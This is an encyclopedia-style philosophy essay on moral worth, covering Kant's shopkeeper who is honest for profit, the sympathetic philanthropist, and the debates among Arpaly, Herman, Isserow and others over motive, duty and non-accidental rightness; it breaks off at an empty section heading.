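# Moral worth: right actions done from self-interest, from inclination and for the right reasons

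## What it means for a right action to have moral worth

Moral worth is the credit or esteem that a person deserves for doing a right action, which is distinct from the rightness of the action. The term goes back to Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), and philosophers still disagree about which motives earn this credit. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, illustrates the distinction with two people who give the same amount to Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity, one out of compassion and the other purely because her accountant urges her to. Both gifts do the same good, and if one is right then so is the other, but the donors do not deserve the same praise.

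Arpaly calls what the gifts have in common their moral desirability, which covers whether an action is right or wrong, how grave a wrong it is, and whether it is the best action available. An action's moral worth is the extent to which it speaks well of the person who does it. The same distinction applies to bad behaviour. Someone who is rude to colleagues under the stress of terrible news may merit less blame than a genius who is rude to them out of indifference to lesser minds. Arpaly therefore allows moral worth to be negative. Most writers keep the term for right actions, and Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, propose "moral counterworth" for the discredit that wrong actions bring. "Right" has a broad sense here. Isserow (2019), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, includes both what morality requires and what is supererogatory, meaning good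 beyond the call of duty, and a gift to Oxfam could be either.

Both Kantians and utilitarians can distinguish an action's rightness from its moral worth. Arpaly thinks students are often wrongly taught that Kantians care about motives while utilitarians, who judge actions by the happiness they produce, care only about results. Kant never denies that a shopkeeper who charges honest prices for the sake of profit does the right thing. John Stuart Mill, the best-known utilitarian of the nineteenth century, held in *Utilitarianism* that the motive has no bearing on the morality of an action, though it has a great deal to do with the worth of the agent. On Mill's view, a man who saves someone from drowning does what is right whether he acts from duty or in the hope of a reward.

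J. Llewellyn Davies, a clergyman, objected to the drowning example. He imagined a tyrant whose enemy jumps into the sea to escape him, and who pulls the man out in order to torture him. Surely, Davies argued, nobody would call this rescue morally right. Mill replied that Davies had confused motive with intention. The intention is what the agent wills to do, and the motive is the feeling that makes him will it. The tyrant's intention includes the torture, so his rescue is only the first step of an act far worse than leaving the man to drown. He therefore does something different from an ordinary rescuer, whereas the Oxfam donors do the same thing from different motives.

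A consequentialist, who judges actions by their consequences, can therefore hold that giving is right because it promotes happiness, and that a donor who gives for that purpose merits more praise than one who is thinking about her taxes. It is less clear whether Mill held quite this view. He writes that a motive affects our estimation of the agent, especially when it indicates a habitual disposition likely to produce useful or hurtful actions. That sounds more like a judgement of someone's character than of a particular gift. Arpaly leaves open how to interpret Mill and relies on the point that judging the action by its consequences is consistent with judging the donor by her motive, which holds whatever Mill meant.

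### Reasons and moral concern

The difference between the donors seems to lie in their reasons. A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone acts. The second donor's motivating reason is that her accountant advises the gift. A right-making reason is a feature of an action that makes it right, such as the fact that a gift will relieve someone's hunger.

Sometimes the consideration that motivates an action also favours it. *Reasons for Action* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. If she does it because the tax will reduce child obesity, her motivating reason is also a good reason for the tax. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which explains her action but does nothing to justify the tax. A consideration that favours an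 action is called a normative reason, and it can be outweighed by others. That a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but if it will embarrass someone badly enough, one ought not to tell it.

Many facts help to make an action right without mattering much in themselves. For example, cutting into a snake bite may be right partly because it drains the venom. Singh points out in *Moral Worth, Credit, and Non-Accidentality* that a taste for draining venom would hardly earn anyone moral credit, so a theory of moral worth based on right-making reasons has to mean reasons with moral significance of their own, such as saving a life. The best-known such theory is the right-reasons thesis, which says that a right action has moral worth when the agent does it for the reasons that make it right.

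Philosophers also distinguish two ways of caring about morality. Concern for morality *de dicto* is wanting to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. A donor who gives to Oxfam because it is the right thing to do shows this concern. Concern for morality *de re* is caring about the things that in fact make actions right, whether or not one thinks of them as moral. A donor who gives because people are hungry may have this concern without thinking about duty.

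Since both donors would send the money, it is hard to tell them apart from outside. Arpaly offers a test in the later paper *Moral Worth: You Can't Have It Both Ways*. A very clever teacher, or a nefarious neuroscientist, convinces two consistently good people, Diana de Dicto and Deirdre de Rey, that morality requires something they have until now rightly refused to do. Diana starts doing it, while Deirdre keeps refusing and might add that if refusing is wrong, she doesn't want to be right. Real people mostly have some of each concern, along with many others. The contrast is also not between warm feeling and cold resolve, a mistake that Arpaly finds common in the literature. Either concern can be vivid or dulled by fatigue, and a man can care about morality even while he is fast asleep.

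Singh avoids the terms *de dicto* and *de re* on the ground that a person can think of rightness, or of the features that make an action right, under various descriptions, and it isn't clear which term would apply to which description.

### Praise, credit and character

To call someone praiseworthy is to say that she deserves praise, which leaves open whether anybody ought to praise her. Arpaly makes this point in a footnote, but it matters, especially for utilitarians, who have to judge praising by its consequences, like any other action. In *Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick argued that a utilitarian may reasonably praise conduct that does more for happiness than an average man's would in the same circumstances, and may praise a motive when making it more common would be a clear gain. A utilitarian may even admire a motive while disapproving of what it led someone to do on a particular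 occasion. By that standard, Oxfam might do well to thank the accountant's client warmly and in public if publicity brings in more donors, though she would deserve no more moral credit than before.

Kant drew a related distinction between praise and esteem. He held that some motives, such as the love of honour, deserve "praise and encouragement, but not esteem" when they happen to lead to something dutiful and useful. As Arpaly reads him, praise in this sense is simply a good way to respond to motives that tend to produce right actions, while esteem is for people whose actions have moral worth. This causes confusion, because contemporary writers tend to call "praiseworthy" what Kant thought deserved esteem. Singh prefers "creditworthy", because praiseworthiness is too closely tied to social factors that have nothing to do with moral worth.

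Deserving credit for a good motive is different from deserving credit for doing the right thing. Singh describes a woman, Dora, who goes to a concert because she falsely believes, on misleading evidence, that the proceeds will go to charity. She has forgotten that she promised a friend she would come, and that promise makes going the right thing to do. At the concert she sees the friend, remembers, and realises that she has kept her word by accident. Her kind motive reflects well on her, but she does not deserve credit for having done the right thing, because her motive had no connection with what made it right.

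The moral worth of an action is also distinct from the virtue of the person who does it, which here means their overall moral character. Isserow borrows an example from the philosopher Julia Markovits, in which a dog-lover risks her life to save a group of strangers. She would have saved her dog instead if it had also been in danger. That may reveal something about her character, but it would be odd to withhold praise for the rescue she carried out.

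Good character seems to affect how we judge particular actions, and Arpaly tries to explain why. Her example is Steve, a teacher who has not missed a class in twenty-six years. We think well of him for this record because it is a sign of devotion to his students. We would think much less of it if it came from a blind work ethic that would have made him just as dependable at managing children in an unsafe fireworks factory. A teacher who used to be indifferent and came to care deeply about his students only a few months ago can earn as much credit for turning up as Steve does. A long record is evidence of deep concern, but imperfect evidence.

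Philosophers disagree about whether deeper moral concern makes a right action itself more praiseworthy. Arpaly holds that, other things being equal, it does. Zoë Johnson King, in a passage that Tal and Tierney quote, replies that when two people act rightly in the same circumstances, the one with the stronger moral concern has a more praiseworthy character but is no more praiseworthy for acting rightly.

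### Kant's vocabulary

Four of Kant's terms recur throughout the debate. He defines duty as "the necessity of an action from respect for the law", where the law is the moral law. To act from the motive of duty is to do something because it is morally required or right, which is more than doing what duty demands. Inclination is any desire or feeling other than respect for the moral law, including sympathy as well as self-interest. Both Oxfam donors, as Arpaly describes them, therefore act from inclination. Yet many readers who willingly deny credit to the accountant's client are reluctant to deny it to the other donor. A maxim is the principle on which a person acts, for instance to help people in need when one can. Kant holds that the moral worth of an action done from duty lies in its maxim and does not depend on what the action achieves.

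The fourth term is the good will, which Kant calls the only thing good without limitation. Intelligence, courage, wealth and even happiness can become bad when they are not accompanied by a good will. A villain's cool head, for example, makes him both more dangerous and more abominable. A good will keeps its value even when it accomplishes nothing. If bad luck or a lack of means defeated its every effort, Kant writes, it would still "shine like a jewel", and usefulness would add nothing to its value. A mere wish to help is not enough, however, and a person of good will must summon all the means within her control.

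Wood argues in *The Good Will* that having a good will means adopting good maxims, whatever leads one to adopt them. He thinks readers are mistaken when they equate the good will with the will that acts from duty, as they often do. On his interpretation, acting from duty is the special case in which a person has to constrain herself because no other incentive is sufficient. Someone could therefore act with a good will and still do something that lacks moral worth in Kant's sense. Wood also separates the good will from virtue, which for Kant is the strength to carry out one's maxims. Kant would say that people with excellent intentions who procrastinate lack virtue but may still have an excellent will.

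### The non-accidentality requirement

Kant thought that when people comply with the moral law from some other motive, their compliance is "only contingent and precarious", because such a motive will produce right actions now and then and wrong ones more often. Many later writers have drawn from this remark a requirement of non-accidentality: an agent deserves credit only if, given her motive, it is not a matter of luck that she acts rightly. Singh reports that nearly everyone in the debate accepts some version of this requirement. A passer-by who happens to break someone's fall from a balcony earns no credit. Isserow adds the case of a rescuer who saves a man on purpose, because the man owes him money. The rescue is deliberate, but given the rescuer's motive, it is an accident that he did what was right. Reliability is not enough to meet the requirement, since a self-interested person could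 act rightly almost every time and still earn no moral credit. Cunningham formulates the requirement as a non-accidental fit between a laudable motive and the right action, but the parties disagree about what the fit consists in. Those who favour concern *de dicto* locate it in the agent's will to do as morality asks, while those who favour concern *de re* locate it in her acting for the reasons that make the action right. Isserow requires only that she act competently from morally relevant concerns, whereas Singh wants her to act on sufficient moral reasons and to treat them *as* moral reasons.

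## The shopkeeper who is honest for profit

Kant's standard example of a right action without moral worth, from the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, is that of a shopkeeper (Arpaly calls him a grocer, and some translators call him a merchant) who does not overcharge inexperienced customers. Duty forbids him to overcharge them, but where there is plenty of trade, a prudent shopkeeper keeps one fixed price for everybody because it is good for business. A child therefore buys from him as cheaply as anyone else.

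Kant grants that the shopkeeper charges the prices duty requires and that his customers get honest service. But Kant denies that this is enough to make us believe the shopkeeper acted from duty or from principles of honesty, because his own advantage required the same prices.

Kant intends this as an easy case. Before he introduces the shopkeeper, he sets aside actions that conflict with duty, since nobody could do those from duty. He also sets aside dutiful actions that people have no immediate inclination to do, meaning no wish to do them for their own sake, and do only because of some other inclination. For example, someone who hates paying taxes might pay them only for fear of prison. Kant thinks it is easy to tell duty from self-interest in such cases, but much harder when the person would have liked to do the dutiful thing anyway.

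The shopkeeper would be a hard case if he loved his customers too much to give one of them a better price than another. Kant says we should not assume any such love, and concludes that the shopkeeper acts neither from duty nor from immediate inclination but only from self-interest. The passage is slightly confusing because the shopkeeper appears directly after the sentence about hard cases, though he works better as a contrast to them. Kant next discusses people who take anxious care of their own lives, which is a duty and also something nearly everyone wants to do.

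Hardly anyone in the later debate disputes that the shopkeeper deserves no moral credit. Singh notes that the main rival theories both imply this. On one theory, credit requires acting on the features that make an action right, and higher profits are not what makes fair pricing right. On the other, credit requires acting because the action is right, and that is not why he charges fair prices. The case therefore cannot settle which theory is correct. Philosophers do disagree, though, about why he gets no credit.

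### Unreliable, or beside the point

One explanation is that the profit motive is unreliable. In the preface to the *Groundwork*, Kant argues that a morally good action must be done for the sake of the moral law as well as conform to it, and he calls conformity from other motives "contingent and precarious". The shopkeeper's fixed price is profitable where there is a lot of trade, presumably because customers talk to each other and can go elsewhere. At a lonely inn, the same motive might favour charging a traveller who will never come back as much as they can be talked into paying. The philosopher Paulina Sliwa similarly describes the shopkeeper's case as a fortunate alignment of profit with what is right.

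Kant makes a similar point about false promises. Someone in difficulty wonders whether to make a promise that he does not intend to keep. It may well be prudent not to, since the lie could cause him more trouble later than he is in now, and losing people's trust would harm him. He might even make it a policy never to promise anything without meaning it. But he would follow the policy only because he worries about the consequences, and Kant observes that abandoning it could sometimes be very much to his advantage.

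Kant also claims that non-moral motives lead to wrong actions more often than to right ones. That seems doubtful for a shopkeeper in a busy town, who may go for years without seeing a profitable chance to cheat. But the reliability explanation needs only the weaker claim that the most profitable action can be unfair.

The other explanation concerns what the shopkeeper cares about when he sets his prices. Charging the child the ordinary price is presumably right because of something about the child, such as that she doesn't know what things cost and a higher price would exploit her ignorance, but the shopkeeper is thinking about his takings. Kant's discussion of promises supports this explanation too. He writes that when a person is truthful from duty, the concept of the action already contains a law for him, whereas a person who is truthful out of worry has to look elsewhere, to the effects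 the action might have on him. Arpaly finds the same idea in Aristotle, who held that defending one's city for fame would not be virtuous.

In ordinary life, a motive that has nothing to do with fairness is usually also unreliable, because sooner or later it will tend to recommend something unfair. To see which of these two flaws explains why the shopkeeper gets no moral credit, we need a case in which the motive is perfectly reliable but still has nothing to do with what makes the action right.

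### A world in which honesty always pays

Arpaly imagines a world in which an invisible hand, Adam Smith's image for the way self-interested trade can serve the public, makes the profit motive reliably produce right actions. A grocer in that world will never overcharge anyone, because overcharging will never pay. Arpaly thinks it still seems accidental that he acts well, and most readers will probably agree. Any credit for the fair prices would belong to whatever arranged the world that way.

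Arpaly compares the grocer with someone who reads Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita* for the love of scandal. The novel, about a man's sexual obsession with a twelve-year-old girl, is notorious and also very good. The scandal lover ends up with an excellent book, but what attracts him to it is irrelevant to aesthetics, just as what attracts the grocer to fair pricing is irrelevant to ethics. Suppose an invisible hand guided the scandal lover too, because publishers allowed scandalous material only in masterpieces. He would then choose superb books as reliably as the finest critic. He still wouldn't have good taste in literature, because he wouldn't be choosing the books for their quality.

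Singh therefore calls Kant's remark about contingency potentially misleading, because it suggests that the problem is what the shopkeeper would do in other circumstances. Singh thinks the shopkeeper's motive must be connected to the rightness of his action in a way that earns him credit for acting rightly, and that a motive doesn't have this connection just by being reliable, however reliable it is. This is hard to deny, but it doesn't yet explain what the connection is.

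A defender of the reliability explanation can answer that the source of the reliability matters. In *Moral Worth and Consciousness*, Robison argues that an action has moral worth to the extent that two facts explain it: the agent is reliably disposed to act rightly in situations like the one she is in, and her own values secure that reliability by shaping what she notices and how she decides. Robison's example is a good conversationalist who cares that other people feel heard. Because she cares, she picks up small changes in their faces and responds well to them, often without realizing it. Robison contrasts this reliability, which belongs to the agent, with reliability that comes from "some God-hand tinkering with the environment", a fair description of Arpaly's imaginary world. Without the tinkering, the grocer would start overcharging even though his values had not changed.

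Robison also argues that a motive with the right content is not enough for moral worth. In Robison's example, Soprano has promised Baritone that he will kill Tenor. Soprano lets Tenor live, partly because he knows that killing is wrong and that Tenor has been loyal to him. But if Tenor had not been loyal, Soprano would have killed him without hesitation. Robison concludes that sparing Tenor has no moral worth, even though Soprano was aware of the features that made it right and acted partly on them. A defender of the content explanation might reply that Soprano's motive does not have the right content. If Tenor's loyalty decides whether Soprano kills him, Soprano is hardly responding to the main reason for not killing people, which would apply just as much to someone disloyal.

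The appeal to values answers the invisible hand objection to the reliability explanation, but it may also bring that explanation close to its rival. Love of profit is one of the grocer's values, and it explains part of his good record even in Arpaly's world, where a lazier grocer who cared less about money might let his prices drift. Since Robison's theory allows moral worth to come in degrees, it might seem to give him a little credit. Robison would not want this, and lists self-interest, along with the smell of baking bread, among the influences that compete with a person's moral values to explain what she does. That classification seems right. But if concern for profit and concern for fairness both lead reliably to right action, the obvious difference between them is their content. A satisfactory account may need both reliability and content, as in Barbara Herman's proposal that right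 action should be the non-accidental effect of an interest in acting rightly.

Explanations that rely on what an agent would have done in other circumstances face a further difficulty. Isserow identifies two plausible intuitions that are in tension. One is that a praiseworthy action is never right by accident, which seems to require that the agent would also have acted rightly if things had been somewhat different. The other is that the worth of what she actually did does not depend on how she might have acted in other circumstances. A second shopkeeper might charge the child the ordinary price because it would be mean to cheat her, but start cheating if he were facing bankruptcy. He is less reliable than the grocer in Arpaly's world, yet he seems to deserve some credit for today's price, and the grocer does not. This counts in favour of the content explanation, at least when the imagined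 temptation is far from the person's actual situation.

The content explanation depends on a view about what makes fair pricing right, and Arpaly's comparison may oversimplify this slightly. A utilitarian counts the shopkeeper's happiness along with everybody else's, so his profits matter somewhat and could even be a small part of what makes his prices right. The utilitarian can still deny him credit, on the ground that he cares about his own happiness only because it is his and would happily sacrifice other people's for it.

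### Motives that nobody can see

The example stipulates the shopkeeper's motive, but in real life we have to work out what people's motives are, and Kant was pessimistic about our ability to do so. In the second section of the *Groundwork* he writes that experience can never establish with complete certainty that a single dutiful action rested on moral grounds alone. Even when we examine ourselves as hard as we can and find nothing except duty that could have moved us to some great sacrifice, we cannot safely conclude that no hidden impulse of self-love was the real cause. We like to credit ourselves with nobler motives than we have, and moral worth depends on inner principles "which one does not see". Kant concedes, out of love of humanity, that most of our actions conform to duty, but when he looks at the thoughts behind them he keeps finding what he calls "the dear self".

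It is hard to tell whether a real shopkeeper is honest for profit. Even if fair prices were profitable, he might have charged them anyway. We could watch what he does when honesty would lose him money, for instance when a stranger passing through town overpays by mistake. If he runs after the stranger to return the money, he is probably not just trying to earn as much as he can, but he might be proud of his reputation or afraid of God. If he keeps it, we learn that he is sometimes dishonest, but not why he charged a child a fair price last week. Researchers face a similar problem when they ask whether a language model behaves well only for the sake of reward.

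Kant does not infer from his doubts that duty is an illusion. He says we can demand pure honesty in friendship from everyone, even if there has never yet been an honest friend, because the demand comes from reason and not from examples of people who have met it. His doubts therefore don't undermine his account of moral worth, but they make it risky to apply to anyone, including oneself. He would presumably have the same doubts about a shopkeeper who sincerely says he has never cared about money.

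### Why it matters if the price is the same

The child pays the same whatever the shopkeeper's motive, but the motive still matters to other people, partly because it helps them predict what he will do when circumstances change. John Rawls had a related concern about politics. As Sharadin (2018) points out in *Consequentialism and Moral Worth*, Rawls preferred a society in which citizens cooperate for the right political reasons to one in which they behave identically out of their own particular interests. But prediction cannot be the only reason the motive matters. In Arpaly's invisible-hand world, the shopkeeper's motive would give his customers nothing to worry about, yet he would still seem to deserve less esteem than an honest man.

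Kant can say that a good will has value in itself, whatever it achieves. Consequentialists have more trouble explaining moral worth, especially if their theory is self-effacing, meaning it implies that people should not be guided by it. Suppose an action is right because it produces the most happiness, but shopkeepers who try to calculate the general happiness before every sale often get it wrong. They might do more good by keeping to a fixed price out of attachment to the rule, in which case the theory implies that they should. But if moral worth requires acting for the reasons that make an action right, a shopkeeper who does this is doing the right thing for the wrong reason, and his honesty will never have moral worth.

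Sharadin replies that the objection assumes that the right reasons are always the ones that make an act right, which self-effacing consequentialists need not accept. They can instead say that the right reasons are the ones it would be best for people to act on. The shopkeeper who is attached to his rule then acts for the right reason after all. Sharadin also argues that those who give a special status to acting for the right reason should prefer this account. On the usual account, people might occasionally be obliged to act in a way that lacks moral worth, which he regards as a drawback.

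Chappell (2018), in *Consequentialism, Moral Worth, and the Fitting/Fortunate Distinction*, thinks this confuses two questions, which motives are fortunate and which are fitting. Motives are fortunate if it would be best for someone to have them, and fitting if they reflect an orientation toward the good and might be worthy of esteem. The answers can differ completely. Chappell imagines a demon who threatens to destroy the world unless you take a pill that gives you his vicious desires, such as a desire to make innocent people suffer, and then keep them. A good person would take the pill, because she cares more about the world than about the purity of her character. Her new motives would be extremely fortunate, since they save everyone, but still contemptible.

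The same distinction applies to the grocer in Arpaly's world. His love of profit is about as fortunate as a motive can be, since it always leads him to do what is right. If it were also the best motive for him to have, Sharadin's proposal, at least as Chappell presents it, would seem to make profit the right reason for his fair prices and give them moral worth. That would reverse the one verdict nearly everyone agrees on. Sharadin could accept this result and point out that Arpaly's world is very strange, but its strangeness doesn't seem to make the grocer any more admirable.

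Chappell also denies that an obligation to act unworthily would count against the usual account, because the demon case shows that such obligations are possible. This inference is slightly hasty. Taking the pill is itself a worthy action, done from concern for the world, so the case most directly shows that we might have to turn ourselves into people whose later actions lack worth. Still, it is hard to see why a theory should allow that obligation but rule out an obligation to act unworthily. Chappell thinks consequentialists can accept that the right reasons are the right-making ones, provided they correctly identify what makes actions right on their theory. For the shopkeeper, that might be the harm overcharging would do to the child, which he can care about without calculating anyone else's happiness.

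## The philanthropist who helps out of sympathy

The shopkeeper charges a child a fair price for the sake of profit, which has nothing to do with why he owes the child that price. It is harder to deny moral worth to the action of someone who helps out of sympathy, because he is moved by another person's trouble, and that is usually what makes helping right. Kant denies it anyway. If he is right, it can hardly be because sympathy is as irrelevant to morality as profit is.

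### Sympathy, grief and a cold temperament

In the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that it is a duty to help others where one can, and that some people are so sympathetic that they find an inner satisfaction in spreading joy and take delight in other people's contentment "insofar as it is their own work". He stipulates that they have no further motive of vanity or self-interest, which distinguishes them from his shopkeeper. He grants that what they do conforms to duty, and he calls it amiable. But he asserts that it has no true moral worth, because they do not act on the maxim of helping from duty.

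Kant puts sympathy on the same footing as the love of honour, so the sympathetic man deserves praise and encouragement but not esteem. His reason, given a few pages later, is that nobody can have respect for an inclination, whether it is her own or someone else's. She can approve of her own and sometimes even love another person's, by which Kant means regarding it as favourable to her own advantage. So the sympathetic man's neighbours may be very fond of him and glad to have him nearby. The comparison with honour still seems harsh, since a man who loves honour wants something for himself. But Kant presumably means that each man does his duty only when his inclination happens to agree with it.

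Kant then imagines that the same man suffers a grief that extinguishes his sympathy for others. He still has the means to help people in distress, but he is too occupied with his own troubles to be moved by theirs. He tears himself out of this "deadly insensibility" and helps them anyway, solely from duty. Kant says his action now has authentic moral worth for the first time, even though he might be giving the same sum to the same beggar as before.

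Finally, Kant describes an honest man who has always had little sympathy. He is cold by temperament and indifferent to other people's sufferings, perhaps because he bears his own with unusual patience and expects others to do the same. He is not by nature a friend of humanity, though Kant adds that he would not be nature's worst product. If he helps people from duty, he can give himself a far higher worth than a good-natured temperament could have. Kant says that the worth of character begins here, and calls it "moral and the highest without any comparison".

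Kant says that the hindrances make a good will shine more brightly by contrast. Just before this, he describes a man who has lost all taste for life, wishes for death, and keeps himself alive from duty. In each case Kant takes away the inclination so that only duty is left to explain what the man does. This is easy to misread as a recommendation to be miserable or cold, and Friedrich Schiller famously made fun of it. But the cases don't show that the inclination would have spoiled the action if it had been there too. Richard Henson later distinguished two models of moral worth on that question.

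Kant gives further reasons for preferring duty to sympathy, though they don't quite establish his verdict. He argues that feelings cannot be commanded, so he thinks the scriptural command to love our neighbour, and even our enemy, must mean that we should help them from duty, even against a natural aversion. This explains why duty has to be able to move the grieving man, but not why sympathy should earn no esteem in a man who has it. Kant also argues that moral worth can't lie in an action's effects, because other causes could produce the same effects, including other people's happiness, without any rational will. A mild winter, for example, might do as much for the poor as a generous neighbour. But someone who admires the neighbour will say that she admires his concern for the poor, which a mild winter doesn't have.

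Kant still sees value in sympathy. In his later *Metaphysics of Morals* he holds that we have a duty to use our sympathetic feelings to promote benevolence, and suggests that nature gave us these feelings to do what the thought of duty alone might not accomplish. Arpaly describes the Kantian position as one on which we must cultivate compassion "just in case", because it is likely to make us do the right thing when the motive of duty does not.

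### Herman and the art thief

Barbara Herman (1981) gives a fuller argument for denying moral worth to sympathy in *On the Value of Acting From the Motive of Duty*. She defends the view that an action has moral worth if duty requires it and the motive of duty is what determines the agent to do it. She grants that other motives may produce dutiful actions as regularly as one likes, so her case does not rest on how often sympathetic people go wrong.

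In Isserow's slightly modified version of Herman's best-known example, you see an artist outside a museum struggling to lift her painting, and you hurry over and help her because you want to. You have done the right thing. But suppose the person had been a thief stealing the painting. Sympathy is a response to someone's struggle, and a thief can struggle just as much, so Herman concludes that the same desire would have led you to help with the theft.

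More generally, Herman points out that some of the actions that a desire to help would produce are wrong. The desire is to make things easier for someone, whether or not doing so is right. When a sympathetic person does act rightly, Herman attributes this to a "fortuitous alignment of motives and circumstances". She happened to come across someone whose project was innocent. The rightness of her action is therefore an accident, so the action has no moral worth.

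The motive of duty is supposed to supply what sympathy lacks. On Herman's account, a moral motive must give a person "an interest in the general rightness of his actions". Someone who helps the artist from duty does it because she thinks morality requires it. If she noticed signs that the painting was being stolen, such as a museum label on the back of the frame and a broken window behind her, the same motive would lead her to put it down. When she acts rightly, she has done what she was trying to do, which is why Herman calls the rightness of her action a non-accidental effect of her concern.

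The dutiful helper may still feel sorry for the artist and enjoy helping her. Herman asks only that she not take these feelings as her grounds for choosing to help. Herman also allows that duty can limit what a person does. Nobody does a merely permissible thing, such as taking a walk, from duty, but a person's concern for morality can still stop her if the walk would mean breaking a promise.

Other Kantians give this background role more weight, and let an action have moral worth when duty merely regulates what the agent does from other motives. Isserow explains in *Doubts About Duty as a Secondary Motive* that they are responding in part to the "One Feeling Too Few" problem, that actions done from compassion also seem to have moral worth. On their view, a woman who helps the artist out of sympathy, but would never knowingly help a thief, might deserve credit. Herman's view is stricter,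 because she requires duty to be the motive that determines what the agent does.

### Whether duty does any better

Thomas Hurka, in *Many Faces of Virtue* (2014), replied that Herman's argument counts equally against the motive of duty if that motive is simply a desire to do what is right. As Isserow reports his reply, a dutiful person might falsely believe that her duty to help others takes priority over any duty to respect property. She would then be acting from duty when she carried the stolen painting to the van. Hurka suggests it may be charitable to read Herman as assuming that a Kantian agent *knows* her duty as well as being motivated by it. Paulina Sliwa has since built a theory of moral worth on a requirement of this kind.

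Adding knowledge does solve the problem for the dutiful helper, but the sympathetic helper could have knowledge too. If she knows that the painting belongs to the woman carrying it, she is in no danger of assisting a theft. Herman has a good answer. The dutiful person helps the thief only by mistake, and she would stop if somebody corrected her. A person who had nothing but sympathy could know about the theft and still be sorry to see the thief struggle. Knowing that it is wrong to help will therefore stop the dutiful person, but it need not stop someone moved only by sympathy.

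Isserow doubts that many people have sympathy of this kind. She thinks it is a considerable leap to conclude that someone who wants to help an artist would help just anyone. She would gladly help a friend set up a new computer, but it doesn't follow that she would gladly help her set off a nuclear bomb. People's desires to help are more discriminating than Herman's example suggests. One might add that sympathy itself can make a person more discriminating, since they may also feel for the museum's staff and the visitors who came to see the painting.

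Isserow does not think this solves the problem, because a Kantian can agree that the sympathetic helper is unlikely to assist a thief and still object that nothing in her motive guarantees that she wouldn't. Isserow ultimately replies that moral worth doesn't require this guarantee. Some parents are a little too devoted to their children, and might refuse to let them bear a tiny burden that would greatly benefit many children who are worse off. We can worry about this and still think the parents praiseworthy when they rightly make enormous sacrifices for their children.

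To explain why some hypothetical questions seem important, Isserow imagines that she has jumped into dangerous rapids to save her poodle. A bystander refuses to praise her because she wouldn't have jumped in for a heavier dog, such as a Great Dane. This complaint is silly, even if it is true. If he says instead that she wouldn't have jumped in without an audience, he seems to have a point. Isserow thinks the second remark matters only because it suggests that she actually jumped in for applause rather than out of concern for the dog.

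By this test, learning that a woman would also have helped a thief doesn't automatically discredit the help she gave the artist. It shows that she may overlook or underrate some morally relevant considerations, but it doesn't suggest that she had a hidden motive. She was moved by the artist's difficulty, which is itself morally relevant. On Isserow's account, she can deserve credit if she was also justified in believing that she ought to help, and this justification might come from compassion as well as from reflection. Isserow leaves open whether such an action has moral worth, and claims only that its being accidental doesn't rule this out.

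An objection from within Kantian ethics concerns how much Herman's thesis assumes about duty. In *Non-accidental rightness and the guise of the objectively good*, Kahn interprets her as claiming that actions done from duty are a subset of right actions, so that acting from duty can never lead anyone to do wrong. Kahn then considers this alongside the thesis of Christine Korsgaard, another leading Kantian, that rational agents always represent their ends as objectively good. Roughly, people always believe they are fully justified in what they do, and so believe they are doing nothing impermissible.

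Kahn argues that the two theses together make moral evil impossible. A person who does wrong has either tried to act rightly and failed, or has not tried. Herman's thesis excludes the first possibility, because it holds that the motive of duty always leads to right action. Korsgaard's excludes the second, because it holds that everyone always aims at what they take to be good. Since people plainly do evil things, at least one of the theses must be false, and Kahn recommends giving up both.

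A defender of Herman could escape this argument just by rejecting Korsgaard's thesis. But Kahn also argues directly that Kant did not think the motive of duty infallible. The philosopher John Hardwig had suggested that for Kant there are no mistaken beliefs about duty. If so, a merchant who gives correct change because he believes it his duty can't be wrong about that, and the motive of duty can't lead him to act wrongly. Kant does say that even the most ordinary understanding can easily see what morality requires. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, however, he admits that people sometimes err in judging whether something is a duty. He adds that when someone is aware of having followed his conscience, no more can be demanded of him as far as guilt or innocence is concerned. Hurka's dutiful accomplice therefore seems possible on Kant's view. She would be innocent, but her action would still be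 wrong, so it could not have moral worth.

Herman may not need duty to be infallible. A good archer's hits are no accident, although she sometimes misses, and Herman could say the same of a person who aims at acting rightly and usually succeeds. Her remark about classes of actions does suggest Kahn's stronger reading, but she could give up that remark and still hold that an agent must aim at the right thing to deserve credit. The museum case would then prove less than it seemed to. It was meant to show that sympathy is defective because it can lead to wrong actions, and on this weaker reading duty can too. The remaining disagreement would be about what a person must aim at. Herman thinks it must be acting rightly, whereas on the right-reasons thesis it is enough to aim at something that makes the action right, such as relieving the artist of her burden.

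### Herman's later account of duty

Herman has since developed a richer account of what duty requires in *Duty and Deontology*, a lecture published in 2024. She objects to the idea that a moral agent faces a set of options, picks the required one, and is then done until the next set arises. She describes duties as the action-facing side of fundamental moral values. On her view, a duty directs a person to keep attending to the value behind it as the situation changes. It applies to what she calls "complete actions", which extend over time and include the agent's motive.

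One of Herman's examples is a trip to the dentist. A careful dentist who works in silence may cause as much pain as one who says what is about to hurt and asks the patient to speak up if it becomes too much. She thinks the moral situation is still different, because the second patient has a say in what happens to her. General consent at the start would not give her that say, since people can be wrong about how much pain they can stand. The patient may also decide to stop talking and let the dentist finish, and a dentist acting on the duty will respect that too.

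Herman applies the same idea to helping. It can be obvious that someone needs help but hard to tell what kind, and when the need is intimate or lasting, the help may shape how that person's life goes. Herman says that even a helper with plenty of experience, who can reasonably judge what would be best, has a duty to talk to the other person and, where possible, to share authority with them or cede it. Some kindnesses, such as a small birthday present, don't require this. But a helper who bypasses other people's judgement can wrong them even when she intends only their good.

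This changes the complaint against the sympathetic philanthropist. In the 1981 argument, the complaint was that he might help with the wrong project. He might also help with the right project in the wrong way, by taking it over. Kant's description makes this plausible, because his philanthropist delights in other people's contentment insofar as it is his own work, and such a person may prefer doing things for people to letting them decide. The dutiful helper therefore needs more than a readiness to stop carrying paintings if they are stolen. Her motive has to guide her throughout, as she finds out what the other person wants.

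It also makes the line between an action's rightness and its moral worth less sharp than it was in the case of the shopkeeper. If a duty requires a certain motive, a helper who doesn't care whether the other person has a say may not have fulfilled the duty, let alone earned credit for it. That would be awkward for a theory of moral worth that begins with two people doing the same right thing from different motives. The museum case was meant to favour duty over sympathy, but the later view does not clearly do so. A compassionate person who listens well might do most of what Herman asks, while someone with a strong sense of duty might lecture the people she helps.

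### How much each helper cares

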